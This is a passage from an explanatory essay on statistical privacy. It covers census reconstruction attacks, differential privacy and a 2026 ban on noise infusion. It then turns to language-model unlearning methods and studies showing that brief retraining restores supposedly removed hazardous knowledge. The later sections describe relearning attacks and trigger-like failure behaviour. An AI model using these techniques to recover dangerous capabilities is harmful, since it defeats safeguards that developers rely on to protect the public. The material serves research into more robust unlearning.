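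Instead they compared the attack with two guessers. Both start from the same list of sexes and age bands as the reconstruction and guess only race and ethnicity. The *modal guesser* always picks the block's most common combination of race and ethnicity. The *proportional guesser* picks at random, in proportion to each combination's share of the block, so it is right at most Σ *p*ᵢ² of the time, where *p*ᵢ is the share of combination *i*. In a block with nine white residents and one Asian resident, the modal guesser is right for about nine people in ten and the proportional guesser for at most about 82 per cent, but both do badly on the Asian resident.

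The researchers then picked out the people most exposed to the attack. These people differ from the commonest race and ethnicity in their block, nobody else there shares their sex and age band, and the tables for the block have only one solution. The precision of each method, in per cent, was:

| People and outside data | Reconstruction | Modal guesser | Proportional guesser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, commercial data | 41.2 | 45.9 | 39.9 |
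| Everyone, best case | 77.9 | 76.6 | 66.3 |
| Most exposed, commercial data | 95.4 | 3.3 | 20.9 |
| Most exposed, best case | 95.2 | 2.5 | 20.2 |

The first row supports the critics. With commercial data, the modal guesser was correct for 76.3 million people, nearly 8 million more than the reconstruction. The figure of 52 million, or its successor, is therefore poor evidence of a breach. The last two rows are much better evidence. They include only people the modal guesser gets wrong, so it necessarily fails there, but the proportional guesser is a fairer comparison and is correct for only about one in five.

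The group is also much smaller than the headline figures, at about 3.4 million people. In the best case, the attack found a matching record for 2.4 million of them and was correct for 2.3 million. Swapping had protected most of the rest, because the swapped file had no record in their block with their sex and age band. With the commercial data, the attack was correct for 560,000.

The 95 per cent figure relies on information that an outsider in 2010 would not have had. Abowd and colleagues used the confidential file to decide who belonged to the group, and they counted only those entries in the commercial data that put the right person in the right block. An outsider could not have told which entries those were, and would have had less reason for confidence. The researchers point out that better outside data existed by 2020.

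### Whether reconstruction is a general threat

In *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification* (2023), Krishnamurty Muralidhar and Josep Domingo-Ferrer disputed the broader claim that publishing accurate statistics exposes the database behind them. They argued that many different databases may fit the same tables, in which case an attacker cannot tell which one is right. They held that traditional methods can prevent reconstruction if agencies use them properly, and that the size of the areas for which an agency publishes exact counts matters more than the method. They also warned that measuring re-identification risk by the quality of a reconstruction exaggerates the risk.

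Abowd and colleagues answered the first point for the 2010 census by calculating how far solutions can differ. They began the calculation in 2019 because they had similar worries, and found that solutions could differ very little. They also measured re-identification separately, as the critics ask. But the critics' point about geography still holds, and the Bureau's results arguably support it. The attack depended on exact counts for blocks, many of them tiny, so it provides little evidence about tables for whole counties.

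Even when several solutions fit, an attacker may be able to tell which records are likely to be real. Dick, Dwork and colleagues showed this in *Confidence-ranked reconstruction of census microdata from published statistics* (2023). Their method runs a randomised search many times and ranks each candidate record by how often it appears. They compared it with guessers who know the population the data came from but not the published statistics, which is a more demanding control than random ages. The highest-ranked records were real far more often than the guessers' records, so the attack was using information about the particular dataset.

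Another complaint about the Bureau's experiment is that race and ethnicity are not very secret. Abowd and colleagues say these were only an illustration, and that the same approach could reveal an adopted child, a same-sex marriage or a household that has broken the occupancy limit in its lease. Steed, Qing and Wu (2025) tested the last of these in *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Public Statistics to Residents of Subsidized Housing*. Tenants may leave children or other relatives off a census form for fear of eviction. The researchers showed that a simple, inexpensive attack, combining census tables with public figures from the US housing department, could have picked out subsidised households that exceeded occupancy guidelines in 2010. On synthetic data, random swapping like the Bureau's did little to reduce the attack's precision, but a differentially private method like the one used in 2020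 did reduce it. Their study answers the complaint more directly than the Bureau's, because a landlord or housing authority could act on the result.

### Other protections under the same attack

The weakness in the 2010 tables does not show that differential privacy was the right remedy, because the Bureau could have swapped more households or gone back to suppression. Abowd and colleagues therefore protected the 2010 records in several ways and repeated the attack each time. They tried swapping 5 per cent of households, swapping 50 per cent, and using the 2020 census system, which adds random noise to the counts. The table gives the results as percentages, and its last column shows precision for the most exposed people in the attacker's best case.

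| Protection | Reconstructed records agreeing with the confidential file | Precision for the most exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping as done in 2010 | 91.9 | 95.2 |
| Swapping 5% of homes | 91.1 | 97.4 |
| Swapping 50% of homes | 62.6 | 77.9 |
| The 2020 system | 36.6 | 21.8 |

The 5 per cent swap protected people slightly less well than the original, probably because it did not concentrate on small blocks. Even when half of all homes were swapped, the attacker was right about more than three in four of the most exposed people it matched. The tables still reveal the true records of people whose homes are not swapped. Under the 2020 system, the attack did hardly better than the proportional guesser's 20.2 per cent.

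The 2020 system was also far more accurate than the 50 per cent swap on most measures, while the 5 per cent swap produced statistics about as accurate as those of 2010. These tests cover one attack, designed and judged by the agency that had chosen the 2020 system, so they don't rule out that another attack would do better.

For suppression, the researchers adapted the rules of the 1980 census to the four main tables that states use to redraw voting districts. The rules would have blanked up to 83.8 per cent of the cells and removed up to 87.7 per cent of the tables for individual blocks. They still would not have guaranteed protection, because they have no complementary suppression. Mapmakers need figures for nearly every block, because districts must have roughly equal populations and nobody knows their boundaries when the Bureau publishes the data.

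### The 2026 ban on noise

The Department of Commerce, which oversees the Census Bureau, took a different view of these trade-offs in June 2026, when it banned noise infusion in DAO 216-26. The order, *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), permits suppression only where the law prohibits coarsening or where coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usefulness. It does not discuss reconstruction attacks. Existing confidentiality law still applies, so the Bureau cannot publish a table that neither coarsening nor suppression protects well enough.

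In August, the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) gave a fuller explanation of the order. It cites concerns that noise had made statistics less accurate and less trustworthy, and calls the order a positive shift. It also classifies swapping and synthetic data as noise infusion, so the order rules out swapping, which was used in 2010, as well as the method used in 2020. According to APDU, even critics of the 2020 methods have deep concerns about the order.

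Dwork and her co-signers, who include other leading privacy researchers, argue that the order will produce less useful statistics, weaker protection, or both. They say coarsening and suppression worked well enough for most national totals but failed for detailed figures on small places and narrow industries, so agencies began adding noise. The Bureau has swapped census records since 1990, added noise to its quarterly workforce figures since 2002, and used differential privacy for commuting data since 2008. APDU adds that modern methods often give more accurate figures than rounding.

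Dwork and her co-signers also say that the order bypassed legally required procedures and serves a political interest. As evidence, they cite an explainer from the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by Russell Vought, the White House budget director. In it, the group complains that differential privacy would make it impossible to establish individuals' citizenship status even if the census asked about it. The explainer shows what one influential group wanted, though the order gives accuracy as its reason. *APC, APDU, COPAFS, ICPSR, and PAA Statement on Commerce’s Disclosure Avoidance* (2026), a joint statement by the Population Association of America and four other research and data organisations, criticises the lack of transparency.

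The delay to the American Community Survey, an annual source of local figures on subjects such as income, housing and education, was shorter than data users had feared. On 4 August the Census Bureau (2026) said it had no release date for the one-year results for 2025 because it was assessing the order's impact. A month later the Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users, wrote to the Commerce Secretary in protest. The Bureau then scheduled the results for 29 October and released its press kit, *2025 American Community Survey 1-year Estimates* (2026), that day.

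The five-year results, which combine more responses and cover smaller places, are a harder case. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) said it was working to release them in January 2027. It had scheduled the previous set for 29 January 2026, so the timing alone is not evidence of another delay. However, Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss* (2026) reports that Bureau officials conceded in August that the rule would make some data impossible to publish.

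The order does not affect earlier publications, and the Bureau may still use internal files that already contain noise, provided it adds no more. The Bureau expects to move the American Community Survey fully to permitted methods by 2029. For the 2030 census, it plans to release trial tables for public comment in mid-2027. Those tables must include block counts that mapmakers can use, produced without swapping or added noise. The 1980 suppression rules would have removed most of the block tables that mapmakers need.

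## What differential privacy promises and what it leaves open

The Census Bureau adopted differential privacy after attacking its own 2010 tables, and the 2026 order now forbids it. Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that produces statistics, not of any particular table. The procedure must involve chance, and every possible result must have nearly the same probability whether or not the dataset includes any given person's record.

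### The definition

Let *M* be a randomised procedure, and let *x* and *x*′ be two datasets, one of which has exactly one record more than the other. *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *S*] + δ.

The probabilities come from the procedure's random choices, because the datasets are fixed. Either dataset can take the role of *x*, so the inequality holds in both directions. Apart from δ, e^ε is the largest factor by which one record can change the probability of any result. This factor is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1, and 22,000 when ε is 10.

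The other parameter, δ, is an allowance for results that break this limit, and it has to be very small. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022) point out in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* that a procedure that picks one of *N* records at random and publishes it in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/*N*. Agencies therefore normally set δ below 1/*N*.

Some versions of the definition compare datasets that differ only in that one record has been replaced. The 2020 census used this kind of version because it published the total population exactly. A replacement is a removal plus an addition, so it counts as a change of two records under the definition above, as *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) notes.

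### A count with noise

Suppose that a clinic wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain disease. One patient can change the count by at most 1. The clinic can therefore satisfy the definition, with δ = 0, by adding a random number *z* from the Laplace distribution, whose density is

*f*(*z*) = (ε/2) × e^(−ε|*z*|).

This density peaks at zero and falls exponentially on both sides. With ε = 1, the published figure is within 3 of the true count about 95 per cent of the time.

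Now suppose that an attacker knows the diagnosis of every patient except Ana, and that 40 of the others have the disease. The true count is 41 if Ana has it and 40 if she doesn't. The clinic publishes 41.7, so the noise was either 0.7 or 1.7. The first is more likely by a factor of e^(−0.7)/e^(−1.7) = e, or about 2.72, and by Bayes's rule the attacker multiplies the odds that Ana has the disease by this factor. Any published figure of 41 or more gives the same factor, which is the largest possible. Any figure of 40 or less divides the odds by it, and 40.5 leaves them unchanged. An attacker who initially gave Ana a 50 per cent chance of having the disease therefore ends up between 27 and 73 per cent, and one who started at 1 per cent can reach at most 2.7 per cent.

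With ε = 0.1, the first attacker could reach at most 52.5 per cent, but the noise would be ten times as large. Dwork writes in *Differential Privacy* that the noise should be proportional to the largest change one person can make to the whole answer, divided by ε. If the clinic counts patients by age group, each patient appears in only one cell, so the clinic can add the same amount of noise to each cell as it would to a single count and still have ε = 1 for the whole table.

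### Processing, repetition and groups

Once the clinic has published its figure, further analysis can't weaken the guarantee unless it uses the patients' records again. The inequality covers every set of outputs, including whichever set would lead an analyst to a particular conclusion. Whatever outside information an attacker has, the figure multiplies their odds by at most e^ε. Cell suppression is much more vulnerable to outside information. Abowd and colleagues note that an attacker who learns a single hidden value may be able to undo an arbitrarily large part of the suppression pattern. The clinic can also publish its code and its value of ε, keeping only the random numbers secret, whereas agencies that swapped records had to hide how many they swapped.

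If one release satisfies the definition with ε₁ and another with ε₂, together they satisfy it with ε₁ + ε₂, because the two factors multiply. The δs also add up. An agency can therefore set a limit on total privacy loss, its *privacy-loss budget*, and divide it among everything it publishes.

A budget also deals with the averaging attack. If the clinic answers the same question a hundred times with ε = 1 each time, the total ε is 100. To keep the total at 1, it must use ε = 0.01 for each answer, which makes the noise a hundred times larger. Averaging all the answers then gives a typical error of about 14, ten times that of a single answer at ε = 1. Adding up the ε values is a cautious way to calculate the total, and more precise methods give smaller totals for long series of releases.

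Protection also weakens for groups of records. Let *x*, *x*′ and *x*″ be datasets that differ by one record at each step. Applying the definition twice gives

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × (e^ε × Pr[*M*(*x*″) ∈ *S*] + δ) + δ = e^(2ε) × Pr[*M*(*x*″) ∈ *S*] + (1 + e^ε)δ.

For a group of *k* records, ε becomes *k*ε and δ becomes δ × (e^(*k*ε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1). *Private Counting of Distinct and k-Occurring Items in Time Windows* (2022) states the result in this form. More simply, the new δ is at most *k* × e^((*k*−1)ε) × δ. With ε = 1 and δ = one in a million, the first formula gives a group of five ε = 5 and a δ of about 0.00009. For a group of 15, the new δ is 1.9, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1. The procedure may still protect such a group to some extent, but the definition doesn't guarantee it.

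Groups matter because people's records can be related. If Ana's disease is hereditary, her relatives' records also contain information about her, and an attacker who knows this can learn more about her than the limit for one record suggests.

### Why no useful release can teach nothing

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a stricter goal, that access to a statistical database should teach nothing about an individual that one could not have learned without it. Differential privacy doesn't meet this goal. Dwork (2011) gives the example of a study which finds that smoking causes cancer. Mary, who smokes, has to pay more for insurance as a result. The study has revealed something about her health and cost her money, and it would have done both if she had never taken part. (It also helps her, because she joins a programme to give up smoking.)

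Dwork and Naor (2010) prove in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that no useful release can meet Dalenius's goal in general. Their example is a database that gives the average height of women of each nationality. Suppose an attacker has heard that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. The attacker learns little from this alone, but can combine it with the database to work out her exact height, whether or not she is in the database.

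The proof shows how to construct such a hint for any useful release. A useful release must tell its readers something they could not have guessed. Someone who knows the data can convert that information into a random-looking string of bits and use it as a key to encrypt a secret about any person. The encrypted secret is the hint. It is meaningless on its own, but every reader of the release can work out the key. If the release contains noise, an error-correcting code lets readers recover the same key from slightly different figures. Encryption does not keep the secret from the attacker as it ordinarily would, because the attacker is also a legitimate reader of the release.

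Dwork and Naor concede that their attacker is "arguably contrived", and they recommend replacing Dalenius's absolute standard with a relative one rather than giving up on confidentiality. A harmful disclosure may still happen to Ana, but it must be almost as likely if she stays out of the data. The Bureau's researchers judged their own reconstruction attack by the same standard. A test that compared an attacker's beliefs before and after a release would instead count every scientific finding as a privacy violation, as *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes.

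### The 2020 census system

For the 2020 census the Bureau built a system called the TopDown algorithm. In the first phase, it adds noise to counts for the nation, states, counties, tracts, groups of blocks and single blocks. The noise follows a bell curve restricted to whole numbers. In the second phase, the system searches for a table of the national population that is as close as possible to the noisy national counts and has no negative or fractional counts. It then does the same for the states, requiring the state tables to add up to the national table, and continues down to the blocks. The result is a file of artificial records, one for each person counted, from which the Bureau compiles its tables.

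Insofar as the second phase uses only noisy counts, it doesn't reduce privacy, but it does affect accuracy. A noisy count for an empty block may be −3 or 3, and the system can't keep the −3 because published counts can't be negative. In a test on 2010 data, Abowd and colleagues found that blocks with housing or other living quarters but no residents gained 2.7 people on average, while blocks with large populations tended to lose a few. The average error in total population was 4.9 people for a block and 1.8 for a county.

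The Bureau added no noise to some figures. It published the exact population of each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico, because state populations determine seats in the House of Representatives. It also published exact counts, for each block, of housing units and of each type of occupied *group quarters*, such as prisons and student halls, though not of the people living in them. Publishing a figure exactly amounts to an infinite ε for that figure, so the Bureau left these figures out of its budget. *Census TopDown* (2022) calls the system's overall guarantees "poorly understood". Bailie, Gong and Meng (2026), in *Differential Privacy Meets Invariant Statistics*, interpret them as applying only to comparisons between datasets that agree on the exact figures, and say that early analysis suggests these figures do little harm. They also note that the guarantee covers records after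 the Bureau has corrected errors and filled in missing answers. One person's original answers may have influenced several such records.

According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau Sets Key Parameters to Protect Privacy in 2020 Census Results* (2021), the budget for the redistricting data was ε = 19.61, with 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing units. A trial version two months earlier had used 12.2, but data users wanted more accuracy.

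These figures assume a δ of 10⁻¹⁰. The Bureau did its accounting in a different unit, ρ, which suits bell-shaped noise, and spent 2.56 on people and 0.07 on housing. One standard formula for converting ρ is

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ)).

The conversion formula, which is fairly loose, gives about 18.2 for the combined ρ of 2.63. The published total is higher because the Bureau converted the two parts separately and added the results, to make comparison with earlier versions easier.

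### What so large a budget guarantees

When ε is 17.14, e^ε is about 28 million, so an attacker who began with odds of one in a million could in principle end up more than 96 per cent sure. Steven Ruggles, the demographer who had disputed the reconstruction attack, said such a high ε would not offer much privacy, according to the Daily Herald's *Census releases guidelines for controversial privacy tool*. Ron Jarmin, then the Bureau's acting director, defended the settings as the best balance between usable statistics and the legal duty of confidentiality.

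Ruggles is right about the guarantee taken alone, but 28 million is an extreme figure. The factor by which the odds change depends on the noise the system draws, and the chance that it exceeds 28 million (e^17.14) is about one in ten billion. For an attacker who knows every other record in the census, the natural logarithm of the factor averages at most about ρ, with a standard deviation of √(2ρ). With ρ = 2.56, a typical factor is about 13, and the factor exceeds 1,200 about 2 per cent of the time, so the attacker can still learn a lot about one person.

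The budget also covers everything in a person's record at once. An attacker trying to find out which of several neighbouring blocks someone lives in can learn it only from the counts for single blocks, because the counts for larger areas are the same whichever block it is. The Bureau gave the single-block counts about 4 per cent of the budget for people, a ρ of 0.10, which the formula converts to an ε of about 3.2. In the trial version it had given them about half of a smaller budget, a ρ of 0.53. The Bureau therefore improved the protection of people's exact location even though it raised the total budget.

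Households are less well protected than individuals. Under the Bureau's accounting, ρ for a group of *k* people can grow to *k*² times its value for one person, as *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) proves, so a family of four could face 16 times the privacy loss. Later data releases also added to the total. Bailie and colleagues calculate that the main 2020 census products together have an ε of 126.78. At that value, e^ε has 56 digits and is useless as a limit on a worst-case attacker, though the privacy loss for single characteristics is much smaller.

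One also cannot rank two systems by ε alone. Bailie and colleagues show that an idealised form of swapping, modelled on the 2010 method, satisfies a version of differential privacy with ε between about 18.3 and 19, close to the ε for the redistricting data. But the guarantee for swapping assumes that attackers know the exact values of far more figures, including every state-level statistic and the number of households of each size in each block. When the Bureau ran its attack against both systems, the 2020 system protected the most exposed people far better than the 2010 swapping did.

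That test is better evidence of the 2020 system's protection than its ε is. Desfontaines, who supports the method, similarly says that the Bureau picked the parameters to get the most useful data at an acceptable level of protection, not because they gave strong provable guarantees.

### Particular records and general patterns

Even with a small ε, differential privacy limits only what anyone can learn from particular records. It is designed to preserve patterns that many records share. Suppose 1,500 of the 10,000 smokers in a study develop lung cancer. Noise at ε = 1 usually changes that count by only one or two, so the finding still holds, as it would if any one smoker had not taken part.

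To hide the finding itself, the researchers would have to protect all 1,500 cases as a single group. Keeping ε at 1 for the whole group would require an ε of 1/1,500 for each record. The noise would then have a standard deviation of about 2,100, which is larger than the count. Dwork and Naor expect protection to break down for large groups, because statistics are published to tell people about large groups.

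## How unlearning methods hide knowledge, and how retraining brings it back

A dangerous capability is a general pattern, not a single record, and a developer who wants to remove one usually starts from a model that has already learned it. Developers commonly fine-tune the model on a new *loss*, a number that training minimizes. Most of these losses have one term that makes the model worse on the forget set and another that keeps it good on the retain set. Whether the knowledge leaves the weights depends on what the first term changes inside the model.

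### Gradient ascent

In ordinary training, the loss for a text *y* that follows a prompt *x* is −log π(*y*|*x*), where π(*y*|*x*) is the probability the model gives to that text. Gradient ascent reverses the sign for the forget set. Developers usually combine it with ordinary training on the retain set, and researchers call the combination *gradient difference*:

*L* = E_forget[log π(*y*|*x*)] − λ × E_retain[log π(*y*|*x*)].

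E stands for the average over a set of examples, and a larger λ puts more weight on keeping the model's other abilities.

The first term has no lowest value, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. Ordinary training and gradient ascent both push on a correct token's score in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's current probability. Ordinary training raises *p*, so its push fades as the model learns, whereas gradient ascent lowers *p*, so its push grows and is strongest when the model has already stopped giving the answer.

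In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. When the model had to forget two of the authors, gradient ascent worked best at the sixth training step and then quickly got worse, and the model's other abilities declined too. They call this *catastrophic collapse*, and models trained this way often produce gibberish.

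The damage from gradient ascent is different from erasure. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of research up to mid-2026, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) conclude that gradient ascent takes the weights along a new path rather than reversing the original training, and leaves the model's internal representations largely intact. The loss only requires the final answer to have a low probability, and a model can achieve that without losing what it uses to work out the answer.

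### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues designed *negative preference optimization* (NPO) to prevent the collapse. They started from a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and dropped the preferred answers. If π₀ is the model before unlearning and β is a positive constant, the loss is

*L* = (2/β) × E_forget[log(1 + (π(*y*|*x*)/π₀(*y*|*x*))^β)].

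Its gradient is the gradient of the ascent loss with each example multiplied by a weight,

*W* = 2π^β / (π^β + π₀^β).

At the start π equals π₀, so *W* is 1 and NPO takes the same step as gradient ascent. With β = 1, *W* falls to 0.18 once an answer is a tenth as likely as it was, and to 0.002 once it is a thousandth as likely, so training then has little further effect on that answer. As β approaches zero, *W* stays near 1 and NPO turns into gradient ascent. In a simple logistic model, Zhang and colleagues prove that the weights' distance from their starting point grows in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO.

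On TOFU, using the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, NPO with a retain term was the only method they tried that could make the model forget a tenth of the authors while largely preserving its other abilities. They counted forgetting as meaningful if a statistical test found no significant difference between certain outputs of the treated model and a reference model. This test compares behaviour, and Lee and colleagues' experiment with Korean showed that a model can pass such a test while its weights still make relearning much faster.

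After unlearning, the models answered questions about the forgotten authors in fluent sentences of the right form but with the wrong names. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the retain term preserves the sentence templates while the forget term changes the facts. The constraint that keeps the model fluent also limits how far its weights move from those that held the knowledge.

### Representation misdirection

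A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, the token's *activation* or representation at that layer. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced *representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU), which works on these activations and ignores the final answer. Its loss is

*L* = E_forget[Σ ‖*h*(*t*) − *c***u**‖²] + α × E_retain[Σ ‖*h*(*t*) − *h*₀(*t*)‖²],

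where the sums run over the tokens *t* in a text. Here *h*(*t*) is the activation at a chosen layer, *h*₀(*t*) is the activation in the original model, **u** is a random direction, *c* sets how far to push, and α weights the retain term. The first term drags activations for the forget set towards one meaningless point, so the later layers have little to work with. The second holds activations for other text where they were. The same paper introduced the WMDP benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge in fields such as biology and computer security.

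The developer chooses the layer at which to measure the activations and the layers to train, as *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) explains. Nothing after the measured layer affects the loss, so the later layers keep their original weights. Someone who wants to restore the knowledge only has to give those layers the kind of activations they received before.

### Treating a topic as a signal to fail

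Gradient ascent and RMU seem to produce models that work in much the same way, although the first is meant to erase knowledge and the second to disrupt it. In *A General Framework to Enhance Fine-tuning-based LLM Unlearning*, Ren, Dai and colleagues (2025) taught two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters about some of TOFU's authors, then used gradient difference or NPO to make them unlearn part of this material. They held out a third group of authors from training. If the unlearning had worked as intended, the models should have treated the forgotten authors like the unseen ones. Before unlearning, the activations for all three groups looked alike. Afterwards, the activations for the forgotten authors were far from those for both other groups, which means the models still recognised the forgotten authors.

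The researchers then put two questions into one prompt, such as where the Eiffel Tower is and who wrote one of the invented books. The models could answer the ordinary question alone, but did worse on it when the prompt also asked about a forgotten author. They had apparently learned to answer badly when the forgotten material appeared. Forgetting also looked most complete where the separation in activations was greatest, but this pattern is weak because it comes from only two models and two methods.

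*Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) compares the effect to a *backdoor*, a trigger in the input that makes a model misbehave. Here the trigger is a word from the forget set, which can appear in a harmless question. The paper proposes adding random noise to activations during unlearning so that such words disrupt the model less. This protects the model's answers to harmless questions but leaves open whether the hidden knowledge is still there.

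Ren and colleagues designed a method that uses this mechanism explicitly. They add a module that redirects the activations when it detects the forbidden topic. The module is less than 0.05 per cent of the model's size, and the original weights stay unchanged. The method might appeal to a company that keeps its model on its own servers, since it does little harm to other answers, but anyone who holds the weights could delete the module.

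A model could lose the answers about a topic and still recognise the topic, so recognition doesn't prove that the answers have survived. Clever prompts sometimes prove it by recovering the answers. When they fail, retraining is the stronger test.

### The retraining tests of 2024

Fine-tuning a model on the forgotten facts and measuring how quickly it relearns them is a poor test of whether unlearning removed them, because fine-tuning would also teach the facts to a model that had never known them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by choosing facts where knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others, such as the years of unrelated events. They made the model unlearn all of the facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. Any improvement on the facts left out of retraining has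 to come mostly from information that was still in the weights.

Their definition of removal is strict. Let *Y* be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and let *U*(θ) be the weights after unlearning. The method has removed the answer only if

*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0,

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the true answer had been 1949, the weights after unlearning should have been no different, apart from the chance variation in training. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so the retraining test is a way of showing that the condition fails.

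They used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and three collections of facts from its original training: dates of twentieth-century events, general-knowledge questions, and deduplicated questions from WMDP. They applied gradient difference, RMU, and a third method that trains the model on wrong answers. In the main results, they allowed each method to reduce the model's performance on other questions by at most 5 per cent. They retrained the model on 628 questions and held back 157 for the test.

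After retraining, the treated models scored at least 88 per cent as high on the held-back facts as the original model did after the same retraining. This does not mean that they regained 88 per cent of the accuracy they had lost, because guessing alone gets about a quarter of four-option questions right. If the original model scored 60 per cent, a treated model with a ratio of 88 per cent would score 52.8 per cent, which is about 79 per cent of the way from guessing to the original score and still most of the knowledge.

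A fourth collection of facts gave a different result. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birthdays, taught the model these birthdays by fine-tuning, and then applied the same unlearning methods. RMU again failed, but the ratio was below 35 per cent for gradient difference and training on wrong answers. After the same retraining, a model that had never seen the birthdays got up to 31.2 per cent of the answers right. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, those two methods may therefore have removed most of that knowledge. Facts added by fine-tuning seem easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining. TOFU relies on facts added by fine-tuning, so success on it is weaker evidence that a method can remove knowledge from pretraining.

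Deeb and Roger also checked that their test can find knowledge that is certainly still in the model. They taught a model birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned them by training only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35 per cent, although the layers that had learned them had not changed. Retraining on some of the birthdays raised it to 83 per cent.

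An attacker may not have any part of the forget set. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned unlearned models on small amounts of loosely related text that did not contain the answers. One small model had unlearned ten TOFU authors by gradient ascent. They fine-tuned it on questions about those authors that never mentioned a particular book, then checked whether it could name the book. Another model had unlearned the Harry Potter novels, and its fine-tuning text left out every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger". When unlearning had been brief, the models produced the missing names more than 70 per cent of the time. Longer unlearning made the names harder to recover. Longer fine-tuning did not always help, and on TOFU, success fell after about 40 steps.

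To test whether hazardous knowledge could be recovered, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on general, publicly available text on related subjects. A language model then scored their answers to 70 WMDP questions. The original model averaged 5.92. Gradient ascent reduced this to 1.67, gradient difference to 1.09 and NPO to 1. After fine-tuning, all three models scored between 5.08 and 5.2. These scores are another model's ratings of how good and relevant the answers seem, which is a less demanding test than whether they are correct. Gradient ascent often leaves a model producing gibberish, so some of the rise may be due to restored fluency. The experiments with missing names are stronger evidence that knowledge returned, because a fluent model would still have to produce the right name.

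Both sets of tests cover methods and models from 2024 or earlier, and the models have no more than 8 billion parameters. Later work has mostly tried to explain the results and to build methods that withstand the same attack.

### Is the forgetting too sensitive to small changes?

If a model has learned one reaction to a whole topic, undoing the reaction for some facts should undo it for the rest. This would account for Deeb and Roger's results, but it doesn't explain why so little training is enough. One proposed reason is that unlearning ends in a *sharp minimum*, a point where the loss is low but rises steeply if the weights move slightly. Almost any further training would then bring the old behaviour back. This would also fit reports that compressing a model by storing its weights less precisely can restore unlearned knowledge.

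Fang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Superficial Unlearning*, studied models that describe pictures and sometimes mention objects that aren't there. An existing unlearning method reduced this habit, and fine-tuning on between 60 and 140 examples of it brought much of it back. Their own method, SARE, tries to make the forgetting less sensitive to changes in the weights. If *F*(θ) measures how much of the unwanted behaviour remains at weights θ, and *R*(θ) measures damage to everything else, the method looks for weights that solve

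min over θ of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of *F*(θ + ε) + *R*(θ) ].

Before each step, the method estimates the small change ε to the weights that would most restore the behaviour, then reduces *F* at the changed weights. To a first approximation, the worst change points along the gradient of *F*, and the inner maximum is *F*(θ) + ρ‖∇*F*(θ)‖. The method therefore penalises the steepness of *F* as well as the behaviour.

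For the model LLaVA-v1.5, 49.4 per cent of captions originally mentioned an object that wasn't there. The older method reduced this to 41.8 per cent, and relearning from 140 examples took it back to 48.9. SARE reduced it to 34.4 per cent, and the same relearning only raised it to 34.6. The result for a second model, mPLUG-Owl, was less impressive. SARE brought the rate down from 69.6 to 37.3 per cent, and relearning raised it to 45.8, which undid about a quarter of the improvement. (It undid about 60 per cent of the older method's.)

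The defence works only within a distance ρ of the trained weights, and an attacker who trains for longer can move the weights further. It also transfers poorly to factual knowledge. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, applied sharpness-aware training to language models and found that it sometimes helped slightly but often weakened other abilities. If sharpness were the main cause, reducing it should have helped more.

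### Changes in directions that retraining easily reverses

Xiao and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the geometry of activations. The activations for a set of texts vary much more in some directions than in others. *Principal component analysis* finds these directions and ranks them by how much of the variation each accounts for. In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a few *dominant components* account for most of the variation, and many *minor components* account for the rest. The dominant components reflect what many texts have in common, such as topic and grammar, while the minor components reflect what is particular to each text.

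They found that unlearning moves activations mostly along the dominant components and barely touches the minor ones. Relearning then reverses the dominant changes, often by more than 90 per cent, and does much less to the others. In a simplified model of training, the share of the change that relearning reverses along a component with variance σ² after *T* steps is roughly

1 − e^(−*c*σ²*T*),

where *c* is a constant. Suppose one component has a hundred times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 90 per cent of the change along the first, it has reversed about 2 per cent along the second, which would need a hundred times as many steps to catch up. This would explain why retraining on some facts restores others. Examples that share a direction push the weights the same way and their effects add up, whereas the pushes along directions particular to each example tend to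 cancel.

This account is compatible with the idea of a signal to fail. A single reaction to a whole topic would appear as a shift common to all the forget-set examples, and retraining reverses shared shifts most easily.

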